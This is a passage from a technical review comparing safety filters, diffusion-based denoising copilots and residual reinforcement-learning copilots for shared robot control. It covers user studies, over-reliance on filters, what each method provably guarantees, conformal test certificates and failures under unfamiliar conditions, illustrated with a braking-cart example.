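The racing filter had many accidents to prevent. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), ten participants steered a four-legged robot between ten cylinders in a laboratory, with and without a copilot. Nobody hit anything in any of the 50 trials, even without the copilot.

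The copilot was given the destination and planned a route to it, using barrier conditions to keep the robot at least half a metre from the centre of each cylinder. These conditions were soft, so the planner could break them at a penalty. The copilot then blended its command with the person's, giving its own a weight of 0.3, or 0.1 while the person was moving the joystick.

| Measure | Manual control | With the copilot |
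|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance to a cylinder's centre | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |
| Time spent closer than half a metre | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Time to reach the destination | 24.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Share of time using the joystick | 88% | 42% |

The first three differences were not significant, and Sambhus and colleagues report no significant safety improvement in the user study. Even with the copilot, the average closest distance was below the half-metre limit. The blending may partly explain this, because it gave the copilot the least influence when a person was actively steering, which is when a dangerous command could occur.

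Sambhus and colleagues found that the copilot reduced effort, measured by the size of the joystick commands, by 51%. Participants felt significantly more assisted with the copilot, and nine of the ten said they would prefer it for long periods of work, although they rated manual control as slightly easier to use. Effort probably fell because the copilot could walk to a known destination by itself, which a pure safety filter cannot do.

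In simulation, the copilot also improved safety. With the most consistent simulated operator, the robot came within half a metre of a cylinder in all ten manual trials and in none of the ten assisted ones. But unlike people, this operator considered only the next step and did not plan a route around obstacles. The human participants may have been too careful for the copilot to make them safer.

### Relying on the filter

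A filter that prevents accidents can also prevent people from learning to avoid them. Oh and colleagues included the final unassisted session to look for this effect. Drivers who never had a filter became faster from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest in the middle session, slowed down without the filter, and finished slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, so they are at most a hint of over-reliance.

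In a study by Chaubey and colleagues, people steered a simulated robot through a maze with and without a filter. Those who started with the filter had already practised by the time they steered without it, yet they took longer than people who had started unassisted. Practice without the filter did not affect times with it.

People who drove more slowly after losing the filter may have become more careful rather than less skilled. One participant reported taking cautious routes without the filter and shorter, more aggressive ones with it. A driver who kept the aggressive habits after the filter was gone would be more dangerous, but neither study tested people for long enough to show whether this happens.

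*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) cites evidence that over-reliance on automation has eroded people's skills in aviation, driving and surgery. Methods based on minimum intervention do not consider learning, which the paper treats as a gap in filter design. A filter can make the smallest possible correction at every bend and still leave the driver unable to judge when to brake. Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act, without touching the controls.

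Another option is to limit the assistance itself. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, use barrier functions to keep a pilot's workload between a lower and an upper limit. They calculate workload from how large the pilot's control movements are and how quickly they change. The lower limit is meant to stop the assistance from doing so much that the pilot loses track of the situation. Both limits come from a simulated copy of the pilot and aircraft that flies without assistance, so faulty assistance can't shift them. The filter can always meet the limits by switching the assistance off. Uzun and Yildiz tested the method only in simulation, on the pitch control of an F-16, with a mathematical model as the pilot.

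### Changing only unsafe commands, or all of them

Safety filters and diffusion copilots are both meant to respect the pilot. A filter changes only the commands that break its safety condition, whereas partial diffusion alters every command, even the safe ones.

Suppose the cart is 20 metres from the wall at 4 m/s and the pilot commands an acceleration of +1 m/s². The filter with ρ = 0.7 passes this command unchanged because it is safe. If demonstrators usually held a steady speed there, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², a denoiser that keeps 90% of the signal variance would reduce the command to about +0.26 m/s² on average, even though the pilot's command was safe.

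At 5 metres, the filter changes the same command to −0.49, while the denoiser in the earlier example sends −1.06 on average. Neither command, held constant, would stop the cart in time. But the filter's condition becomes stricter as the margin shrinks, while the denoiser brakes harder near the wall only if the demonstrators did.

Partial diffusion and filters also differ in how much they can change a command. The bound that Yoneda and colleagues use for partial diffusion depends on the noise level but not on the danger, so less noise means a smaller likely change in every state. A filter has no such bound and may turn full acceleration into full braking at the edge of the safe set.

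In the arm test by Chaubey and colleagues, the safety filter let the robot follow the person's commands exactly whenever they broke no limit. A person using such a filter can learn which commands it will allow. With partial diffusion, the same joystick movement can produce different results because the added noise is random.

Constant blending can reduce a person's sense of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports a study of 24 people using a robot arm. A program mixed the direction of the person's joystick command with the direct route to an object. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. People could usually tell two settings apart when the robot's share differed by 0.2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1.

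People also felt less in control when the arm moved at a larger angle to their command. Collier and colleagues explain this with the *comparator model* from cognitive science, in which people feel in control when an action has the result they expected. They suggest that a robot could track this angle as a rough measure of felt control. The angle would be zero whenever a safety filter passed a command unchanged.

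People judge control by more than whether the machine copies the joystick. In the maze study, participants agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on, even though only the filter could alter their commands. They may have been comparing the robot's path with where they meant to go. A correction that prevents a crash can bring the result closer to what the person expected.

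Gradual assistance isn't always better than a sudden change. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to steer a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera for a remote user. In one, the user nudged the planned route sideways while the robot kept driving itself. In the other, the user pressed a button to take over completely. Two experiments with 20 people each found no significant difference in workload or preference. The users decided when to take control, so the switch could not surprise them the way a last-resort filter can.

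### Why the ratings do not form a ranking

The questions and comparisons differed across these studies, so their ratings are not a sound basis for ranking the copilots.

| Study | What people rated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | control of the car, and whether it sometimes did something unwanted | different people with another filter or none |
| Chaubey and colleagues | whether the robot accurately followed their actions | the same people without the filter |
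| Collier and colleagues | four statements about obedience, control, intention and causing the movement | the same people at different levels of assistance |
| Yoneda and colleagues | whether the copilot was helpful, consistent, responsive, collaborative and trustworthy | the same people without assistance |
| Sambhus and colleagues | ease of use, assistance, trust and preference, among others | the same people with manual control |

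Most of these studies used a five-point scale, but Sambhus and colleagues used seven points. Converting the scores to a common scale would not make them comparable, because "responsive" and "in control" are different qualities. A copilot might react immediately and still do something the person didn't want.

The difficulty of the task also affects the ratings. In the two lunar flying tasks, people rated the diffusion copilot as more responsive than direct control. Without the copilot, most of them crashed nearly every time in Lunar Lander, so almost any effective help could have seemed responsive. The legged robot's operators had less to gain because they were already safe. The ratings might be reversed if the two copilots swapped tasks.

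Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), one group of participants preferred no assistance and another preferred assistance with a barrier. A different mix of participants could reverse the average preference without any change to the copilot.

None of the five studies in the table compared a diffusion copilot with a safety filter. To rank them, researchers would need to tune each for the same task, have people use both, and ask the same questions about each. They would also need to report crashes alongside the ratings, since people may like a copilot that does little to protect them.

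## What each method guarantees

The copilots differ in what researchers can prove about them, although user ratings give no ranking. The guarantees limit different things, over different lengths of time and under different assumptions.

| Guarantee | What it limits | States and pilots | Horizon | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation bound for denoising | distance from the pilot's command, with a chosen probability | any | one command | the network's output stays below a ceiling |
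| Safety argument for denoising | accidents (none happen) | states that the demonstrations cover, any pilot | for ever | every demonstrated action is safe, the denoiser is exact, and the demonstrations cover every state visited |
| Safety filter | accidents (none happen) | states in the safe set, any pilot | for ever | valid certificate, correct dynamics and sensing, complete failure set |
| Residual copilot | average return | an average over the training pilots and starting states | one episode | training met the constraint, and real use resembles training |
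| Certificate from test runs | probability of a bad episode | pilots and conditions like those in the tests | one episode | the copilot stays fixed and the tests are representative |

### How far denoising can move a command

Yoneda and colleagues take their bound from image editing. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖output − input‖² ≤ τ² · (C · τ² + n + 2√(n · ln(1/δ)) + 2 · ln(1/δ))

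τ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and n is the number of values in the input, which is 1 for the cart's acceleration and nearly 200,000 for a small colour picture. C is an upper limit on the squared size of the network's output. The output here is the *score*, the direction in which a noisy input becomes more probable. The term with C accounts for the network's corrections and the other terms account for the random noise, and both parts grow with τ.

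The formula doesn't transfer directly to the copilot. Meng and colleagues derived it for noise added to a full-size input, whereas the copilot shrinks the command as it adds noise. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say the two versions share the same intuition. They also apply the ceiling to the predicted noise instead of the score. The score is the predicted noise divided by the noise's standard deviation, with the sign reversed, so it can grow without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, even if the predicted noise stays small.

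The proof in *SDEdit* also has two gaps. It measures distance from the noised input, not the original. It also assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way.

A similar bound survives all of this. Dividing the noised command by √ᾱ undoes the shrinking and leaves the full command plus noise with τ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. If the predicted noise never exceeds B, adding up the largest possible length of each part gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

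distance ≤ τ · (2B + √2 · √(n + 2√(n · ln(1/δ)) + 2 · ln(1/δ)))

For the cart 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, an ideal denoiser needs a B of at least 7 to handle a command of +1. With δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 1.9 m/s² at ᾱ = 0.99 and 6.2 m/s² at ᾱ = 0.9. The cart's range of commands is only 4 m/s² wide, so the bound at ᾱ = 0.9 doesn't rule out any command.

Even a tight bound would not limit the risk of accidents, because the wall doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, where only −2 avoids a collision, and the pilot commands +1. If the copilot were guaranteed to stay within 1.9 of that command, it would send at least −0.9, which is too weak to prevent the collision. Meng and colleagues make the same point about pictures. If the sketch is far from any realistic image, the output has to depart from it to become realistic. The bound therefore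 guarantees fidelity to the command, but a pilot in danger may need the copilot to depart from it.

### The strongest safety argument for denoising

Yoneda and colleagues write that with a large γ, the copilot's actions "will be safe". They don't prove this, but we can work out what a proof would need.

Suppose the denoiser is exact, so that it draws from the true distribution of demonstrated actions given the noisy one, xₘ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible output x₀ is proportional to

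p(x₀ | state) · exp(−‖xₘ − √ᾱ · x₀‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

The first factor is how often demonstrators took that action in that state. The second is how well the action explains the noisy command, and the pilot affects the result only through this factor. It is always positive, so it can make a demonstrated action more or less likely, but an action that demonstrators never took in that state keeps a probability of zero. This holds for any γ above zero.

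If every demonstrated action leads to another state that the demonstrations cover, and none of those states is an accident, the machine never has an accident, whatever the pilot commands and however long it runs. The covered states play the same role as a filter's safe set. For example, if the cart's demonstrators always braked at between 1.6 and 2 m/s² until they stopped, an exact denoiser would stop the cart in time even if the pilot kept commanding +2.

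The guarantee is as strong as a filter's, but each of its three premises is difficult to meet.

#### Is every demonstrated action safe?

It isn't enough for nearly all of the demonstrated actions to be safe. In the earlier cart example, the demonstrators' accelerations follow a normal distribution with mean −1.8 and standard deviation 0.2. The barrier filter with κ = 1 requires an acceleration of −1.5 or lower in this state, and about 7% of the demonstrated actions don't meet that limit. The last column of the table gives the share of an exact denoiser's outputs that break the filter's condition when the pilot commands +1.

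| Signal variance kept (ᾱ) | Distance of the noised command from the average training input, in standard deviations | Outputs that break the filter's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12.5 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 7% |

An exact denoiser preserves the range of demonstrated actions but not their frequencies. The pilot's command shifts the output toward the weakest braking any demonstrator used, so at ᾱ = 0.9 an action from the rarest 7% becomes almost certain.

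The cart can break the filter's condition once without crashing. From this state, it could still stop after a tenth of a second of any allowed command, including +2. Suppose the pilot holds +1, the copilot draws a new output every tenth of a second at ᾱ = 0.5, and the demonstrators' braking pattern stays the same all the way to the wall. Weak and strong outputs then largely average out, and the cart hits the wall in roughly 2% of runs. That is far below 17%, but the filter would prevent all of these crashes.

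Yoneda and colleagues discarded failed recordings, which removes actions that led directly to a crash but leaves actions that were safe only for a particular goal. In Lunar Reacher, many demonstrators flew straight at a target near the edge of the area. According to Yoneda and colleagues, a spacecraft that misses such a target is very likely to fly out of bounds, which counts as a crash. The copilot isn't given the target, so it can't determine when that approach is appropriate.

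#### Is the denoiser exact?

A trained network only approximates the exact denoiser, and its errors are likely to be largest when γ is small. The network trains only on demonstrated actions with added noise. With little noise, those inputs stay close to the demonstrated actions, but a pilot's bad command can be far from all of them.

The middle column of the table gives this distance for the cart. At ᾱ = 0.9, the noised +1 is on average 7.2 standard deviations from the mean training input. A normal variable falls that far from its mean less than once in a trillion draws, and Yoneda and colleagues had only ten million recorded transitions for Lunar Lander. The formula still defines the right answer for such an input, but the network has had no examples to learn it from.

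More noise makes the inputs more closely resemble the training data by erasing the pilot's command. The mathematical argument holds for any positive γ, but the training data support it best when γ is close to 1 and the pilot has little influence left.

The reverse steps add a smaller error. Each step samples from a normal distribution, which matches the exact distribution closely only when the steps are small. A program with 50 steps can therefore produce an action that lies between two groups of demonstrated actions and that no demonstrator took.

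#### Do the demonstrations cover every state?

No finite set of recordings contains every position and speed, so the network always has to generalise between them. Pilots also make mistakes that take the machine into states skilled demonstrators never reached. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address this mismatch, but they suspect it isn't critical because corrected actions tend to bring the machine back to familiar states.

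In their experiments with γ = 0.4, a surrogate pilot that gave no input crashed in 19% of Lunar Lander episodes and 58% of Lunar Reacher episodes. It would never have crashed if all three premises had held, so at least one fails in practice. Denoising still made a large difference, because the same pilot always crashed without the copilot.

### The filter's conditional guarantee

A safety filter comes with a statement of the following form. If

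- the machine starts in the safe set,
- the certificate is valid, meaning that every state in the set has an allowed command that keeps the machine inside,
- the real machine moves only in ways that the model allows,
- the measured state is correct, or its error stays within stated limits, and
- the failure set contains every accident that matters,

then the machine never enters the failure set, whatever commands the pilot gives. The forward invariance proof covers the barrier version. It makes no assumption about the pilot, so it applies equally to an expert, a beginner and someone trying to crash. The racing filter in *Safety with Agency*, for example, contains no explicit model of the driver's intentions.

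Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter also limits the pilot no more than safety requires. It changes only commands that would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set, so every safe route remains available. The best result a pilot can achieve through the filter therefore equals the best result any safe controller could achieve.

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a particular kind of failure won't happen. They say critics misinterpret such guarantees when they object, as they sometimes do, that these promise absolute safety. In autonomous driving, engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

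#### Testing the premises

Numerical approximations can cause small violations of a safety guarantee that holds in theory. Borquez and colleagues computed a safety value function on a grid for a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles in wind. The two filters that intervened only at the edge of the safe set let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles, because the grid and the time steps delayed the intervention. Filters that intervened earlier kept it clear of them. On a real wheeled robot, they made the late-acting filters intervene at a margin of 0.05 instead of zero, which prevented collisions. They chose this margin by judgement and left a full analysis of the time-step problem to future work.

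Borquez and colleagues also assumed perfect measurements, although the robot estimated its position from its wheels, an inertial sensor and a camera-like floor tracker. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that instead tracks every state consistent with the measurements and protects against all of them. Suppose the cart's sensors read 5 metres and 4 m/s, with possible errors of 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the cart is 4.5 metres away at 4.2 m/s and needs 4.41 metres to stop. Its margin falls from 1 metre to 0.09 metres, and with κ = 1 the filter must brake at 1.96 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s².

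The same trade-off applies to the dynamics, because allowing for larger disturbances, such as stronger wind, shrinks the safe set. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model in which the next state could be anything. Such a model is always correct, but no filter could guarantee safety with it. *Physical AI* therefore calls for uncertainty bounds that engineers can justify, not just large ones.

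No margin makes up for an incomplete failure set. If the designer lists the wall but not a glass table in front of it, the filter can satisfy its guarantee while the cart drives through the table.

The filter's premises can fail too, but engineers can check many of them separately before anyone uses the machine. They can measure the brakes, test the sensors and verify the barrier formula. The denoising argument requires a network to be accurate for every state and every possible command, which is much harder to test.

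### The residual copilot's average

Schaff and Walter constrain an average return, so even successful training guarantees nothing about a single episode or state. The permitted crashes can all fall on one type of pilot, as in the cart example with coasting and accelerating pilots. The average implies no limit for a pilot outside the training group.

Schaff and Walter's general formulation allows several constraints with separate thresholds, so a designer could limit the average crash rate directly instead of constraining the combined return, as they did.

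Training does not guarantee that the copilot will meet its constraint either. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of each family of learning-based controllers. For reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics, which Schaff and Walter use, they list "none intrinsic".

### How small risks add up

Many methods can only limit the probability of failure, either because they learn from data or because the disturbances have no known limits. Hsu and colleagues distinguish limits that apply to each time step, to a run of fixed length, and to all future time. The same probability gives a very different guarantee in each case.

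Risks add up over time steps as they do over repeated actions under a probabilistic shield. With an independent 0.1% risk per step, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

At fifty commands a second, 1,000 steps take twenty seconds. Keeping the risk over an hour below 1% would require a risk per step below about one in 18 million. No constant risk per step above zero can give a useful guarantee indefinitely, because failure becomes certain in the long run.

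In practice, the risks at different steps are rarely independent. The total risk could stay at 0.1% if the same fault causes every failure, such as a sensor that is either broken or working for the whole run, or it could reach 100% if failures never coincide. A designer therefore can't infer much about the risk of a whole run from a limit on each step without also knowing how the failures are related.

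A filter with a valid robust guarantee avoids this accumulation because its risk per step is zero if its assumptions hold. The assumptions may still be wrong, and they are more likely to fail at some point the longer the filter is used. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where occasional failures do little harm, but more problematic for autonomous driving.

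### Certificates from test runs

Engineers can also estimate the risk from tests. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a limited number of tests into a guarantee about the next one. It doesn't require a model of the machine or of the network. For a copilot, it could work as follows:

1. Fix the copilot, including its network and all its settings.
2. Run N test episodes and record the smallest safety margin in each, such as the closest distance to a wall.
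3. Sort the margins and choose the k-th smallest.
4. The smallest margin in the next episode will be at least that large, with probability at least 1 − k/(N + 1).

The proof assumes that the new episode is *exchangeable* with the N tests, meaning that every order of the N + 1 episodes was equally likely. The new episode is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of being among the k worst is k/(N + 1). For example, if the cart never came closer than 15 centimetres to the wall in 99 tests, the next run has a 99% probability of keeping at least that distance.

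That figure is an average over all the sets of tests the engineers might have run, and the set they did run may have been a lucky one. For that set, they can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of future runs will come closer than 15 centimetres.

A certificate of this kind covers a whole episode, so there is no need to add up the risk of each step. It works for any of the copilots. It gives a diffusion or residual copilot a limit on accidents that the training method doesn't provide. For a filter on a real machine, it tests the filter's own certificate, the model and the sensors together.

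#### Correcting a filter's margin

The same idea can correct a filter whose safety value function is only approximate. Engineers pick random states, let the safest controller take over from each, and record how far the computed margin exceeded the margin the machine actually kept. If the excess was below 0.2 metres in 95 of 99 tests, the excess for a new state drawn in the same way will be below 0.2 metres with probability at least 95%. The filter can then intervene at a computed margin of 0.2 metres instead of zero.

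Borquez and colleagues used *scenario optimisation*, a related method that also draws conclusions from random samples, to compute a high-confidence bound on the error of the network that approximates the rocket's value function. This bound has a firmer basis than a margin chosen by judgement.

A guarantee for randomly chosen states may not hold for the states a machine actually visits. A pilot who keeps pushing toward a wall repeatedly takes the machine to the edge of the safe set, where a small error matters most. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by testing complete episodes with the filter running. If they then change the margin, they need to test again, because the machine will behave differently.

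#### What the tests leave open

The certificate covers only pilots like the ones in the tests. If ten people each fly ten episodes, the sample size for a statement about a new person is closer to ten than a hundred, because one person's flights resemble each other. People also change as they get used to a copilot, so their later flights may differ from their early ones. If engineers try several values of γ and keep the one with the best test results, they need fresh tests to certify it.

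To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in a million ends in an accident, engineers would need about three million accident-free episodes. Even then, Hsu and colleagues point out that a system can count as statistically safe while failing systematically in certain rare conditions.

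## How each method fails in unfamiliar conditions

A learned prior works best when the demonstrations resemble the present situation, and a safety filter depends on its model, its measurements and its list of accidents. Conditions are *off-distribution* for a model when they are unlike its training data. Four changes to the cart break different assumptions. In the first three, the pilot keeps commanding +1 m/s². The denoiser keeps half the signal variance, so near the wall it normally sends about −1.69. The filter uses a barrier rate of κ = 1.

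### A state that no demonstrator visited

Suppose the cart is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 3.4 m/s. The recordings may contain no similar state, because a demonstrator who started at 5 metres and 4 m/s and braked at the usual 1.8 m/s² would pass this point at about 3.0 m/s. A weak correction can bring the cart to this state. If the denoiser kept 90% of the signal variance, its average output at 5 metres would be −1.06, and a cart that held this command would reach 3 metres at 3.4 m/s.

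The state is still safe, because full braking stops the cart in 2.89 metres. The filter computes *h* = 0.11 and allows an acceleration of at most 2 × 0.11/3.4 − 2 = −1.94 m/s². Its formula comes from the laws of motion, so it's as accurate here as in any other state.

The denoiser has to extrapolate. If it sends the same −1.69 as before, the cart hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. Even the demonstrators' average of −1.8, with no influence from the pilot, would end in a collision at 0.9 m/s. A network that had learned to brake harder at higher speeds might send −2 and stop in time. Both networks could fit the recordings equally well, so the designer couldn't tell from the training loss which one they had.

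#### How small errors grow

A small error takes the machine into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error tends to be larger. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation to Pomerleau's 1988 work.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) compares an imitator's error when it acts for itself with its error on the expert's recordings. Earlier work showed that this gap grows at most polynomially with the number of steps when actions are discrete, like moves in chess. The paper proves that the gap can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like accelerations. This holds for any smooth, deterministic imitator, even if the machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance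 quickly die out.

The proof uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. The response that suits one destabilises the other. Sending no command would keep both stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error doubles at every step, so an error of one millimetre exceeds a metre after ten steps.

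This result applies only partly to diffusion policies, which generate actions by denoising, because their randomness can depend on the state in complicated ways. On a simulated system built to be hard to imitate, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary imitation, and even less when it carried out four or eight actions before observing the state again (*action chunking*). But sending no command at all eventually did better than every learned policy, because this system settles by itself.

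Chunking has a drawback for a copilot. At fifty commands a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.16 seconds, which is as long as the cart's pilot can hold +1 before a collision becomes inevitable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* also proves that the worst-case error still grows exponentially. With chunks of eight, its lower bound corresponds to growth of about 1.3 times per step. Policies that chose a new action at every step, but based it on older states, did about as well as chunked ones, so the benefit of chunking doesn't seem to come from making decisions less often.

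#### Do corrections lead back to familiar states?

Yoneda and colleagues suspect that corrections bring the cart back to familiar states, but whether they do depends on what the demonstrations contain. If the copilot brakes at 1.8 m/s² at every speed, a cart that is too fast never rejoins the demonstrators' path. The difference between the square of its speed and the square of theirs stays constant, so a cart that passed the 3-metre mark at 3.4 m/s is still moving at 1.7 m/s where the demonstrators stopped. It returns to their path only if the recordings include fast carts braking harder.

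Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result. Plain imitation avoids severe compounding errors if the expert keeps the machine stable and the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the machine may be unstable, they prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponentially compounding errors in the worst case. Yoneda and colleagues suggest adding a policy that steers back to familiar states, but leave this to future work.

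Recordings of failures and their corrections can supply some of the missing states. *Failing Forward* (2026) tested the pretrained model π0.5 on three tasks with unfamiliar objects or clutter.

| Task | Trained on successes only | With corrected failures added | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes in clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
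| Sort unfamiliar fruit in clutter | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Yoneda and colleagues discarded failed recordings, so their training data may lack some of the states a struggling pilot would reach. A residual copilot can also encounter unfamiliar states if real pilots differ from the surrogate pilots it trained with.

### A hazard missing from the recordings

A box now stands half a metre in front of the wall, 4.5 metres from the cart, which is again moving at 4 m/s. If the sensors detect the box, the filter uses the distance to it as *d*. The margin is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 metres, and the filter requires braking of at least 1.75 m/s². The designer doesn't need to collect data about boxes.

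A denoiser that receives only the speed and the distance to the wall still sends a command of −1.69. If the cart holds this command, it needs 4.73 metres to stop, so it hits the box at 0.9 m/s.

If the sensors miss the box, the filter does slightly worse than the denoiser. It brakes to avoid the wall, starting at only 1.5, and lets the cart hit the box at 1.1 m/s. The demonstrators habitually stopped half a metre early, which gives the denoiser a little protection against a hazard that neither method takes into account. If the position estimate were wrong by half a metre, the filter would likewise let the cart hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

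#### Filters with incomplete or wrong perception

*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. When the sensor's range is limited, the filter has to limit the speed as well. If the cart's sensor detects obstacles only within 3 metres, the filter must keep the cart to 3.5 m/s or less, because at any higher speed the cart couldn't stop for a box that had just come into range.

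Errors in the position estimate are harder to handle because they can grow during a run. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports an experiment on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot whose onboard position estimate drifted. A standard barrier filter let the robot collide with an obstacle.

Some remedies use a single estimated position and tend to permit collisions as the error in that estimate grows. Others protect every position the robot might be in. They become overly cautious when the robot might be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, because the better way round is left from some of the possible positions and right from others. Another method learns how much margin to add, and its reported empirical safety is comparable to that of a more cautious version.

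#### Copilots that use cameras

A denoiser with a camera could in principle react to the box. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how a diffusion policy responds to images unlike its training data. They used 30 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grasp a cup, placing the cup somewhere different in each one and leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty.

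When the cup was between two training positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the recorded movements instead of blending the two. It did the same when the cup moved through the empty square or out of the camera's view. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a movement from the training data. It seemed to default to one or two movements for unfamiliar images.

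This failure is hard to notice because the arm moves as smoothly and competently as it does with a cup in front of it. A movement that matches the demonstrations perfectly is therefore no evidence that it suits the scene. He et al. expect policies trained on much more data to generalise better. Yoneda et al.'s Lunar Lander copilot had far more data and received a short list of numbers instead of images, so it may not memorise in the same way.

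Larger pretrained policies generalise to some changes better than others. In *MESA* (2026), which tests policies on matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks, π0 and GR00T-N1.6 lost much of their success when objects were in new places, while π0.5 and two other models lost comparatively little. New versions of familiar objects lowered success more evenly across the models.

*Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) tested policies in simulated tasks with objects placed outside their training positions. Its diffusion policy, which tracks the objects and uses a learned model to predict what comes next, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on average. The model's predictions can be wrong. All the policies acted without a pilot, so the tests don't show whether a pilot's commands would have helped.

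### A floor with less grip

On a slippery floor, the cart can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². As in the earlier example with wind, it needs 5.33 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so a collision is already certain when it is 5 metres from an obstacle. A filter that still assumes a limit of 2 m/s² calculates a one-metre margin.

Nothing looks wrong at first, because the filter requires braking of 1.5, which is exactly what the floor can deliver. The required braking then rises, but the actual braking stays at 1.5. The computed margin reaches zero only after 1.3 seconds, when the cart is a metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The cart hits the wall at 1 m/s. The denoiser's command of −1.69 leads to the same crash, because the floor limits that command to 1.5 too.

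A last-resort filter would let the pilot accelerate for 0.16 seconds before braking, and the cart would hit the wall at 2.1 m/s. A low barrier rate can prevent the crash. With κ = 0.5, the filter starts to correct the same pilot's commands 16 metres from the wall and never requires more than about 1.05 m/s² of braking. The cart would stop in time even though the filter's model of the floor is wrong.

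Knoedler and colleagues saw both effects on a real quadcopter. Their filter used a simplified model that treated position commands as accelerations. With a high barrier rate, the version that assumed this model was accurate collided on all six test flights. It avoided the obstacle when the rate was low enough, but they note that designers can't easily know the right rate beforehand.

#### Robust filters

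A *robust filter* allows for model error in advance. Schoellig and colleagues treat this error as a disturbance, so the filter handles it the way it handles wind. A designer who expects the cart to meet slippery floors could assume braking of only 1.5, which makes the margin *h* = *d* − *v*²/3.

The robust filter's drawback is that it also makes the cart drive more slowly on dry floors. At 5 metres, it allows at most 3.9 m/s, compared with 4.5 m/s for the original filter. If the designer allowed for braking of only 1 m/s², the limit would be 3.2 m/s.

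Knoedler and colleagues' robust version simulates an evasive manoeuvre under 64 sampled disturbance sequences and uses the worst result. It kept the quadcopter safe on all six flights and at every barrier rate they tried. Because it checks only a sample, it doesn't guarantee safety against every disturbance. The benefit was much smaller in simulated races with a small car.

| Controller for the simulated car | Contacts with the track boundary per lap | Crash rate |
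|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 4.53 | 80% |
| Hand-made barrier | 1.38 | 15% |
| Simulated manoeuvre, model assumed exact | 1.23 | 12% |
| Simulated manoeuvre, robust | 1.13 | 9% |

A crash means the car hit the boundary and stopped. Most of the improvement came from having a barrier of any kind, and even the robust version crashed in 9% of cases.

Another way to make a filter robust is to subtract a fixed amount c from the predicted margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

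*h*(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − s) · *h*(current state)

where s is the share of the margin that one step may use up. If the real margin after each step is never more than c below the prediction, the real machine satisfies the original barrier condition. In one step of 0.1 seconds at 4 m/s, full braking on the slippery floor leaves the cart with about 10 centimetres less margin than the old model predicts. So c has to be about 0.1 metres.

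With that c and s = 0.1, the filter requires full braking immediately at 5 metres. One step later, no allowed command satisfies the condition. The extra margin can't prevent the crash, which is already certain, but it gives the filter a warning after 0.1 seconds instead of 1.3.

#### Adaptive filters

An *adaptive filter* updates its model while the machine is running, so it doesn't always have to assume the worst-case grip. But it can't measure the grip of a floor it hasn't reached. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this problem on a motorway, where the filter learns the friction of each stretch of road only when the car enters it. Braking is a valid backup on normal road, but braking alone may not prevent a collision with an obstacle on or beyond a slippery stretch.

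This leaves little time in the cart example. Suppose only the last 3 metres of the floor are slippery and the filter identifies the new braking limit as soon as the cart reaches them. The original filter, with κ = 1, lets the cart reach that point at about 3.1 m/s. The highest safe speed there is 3.0 m/s, so the cart hits the wall even though the filter adapted instantly.

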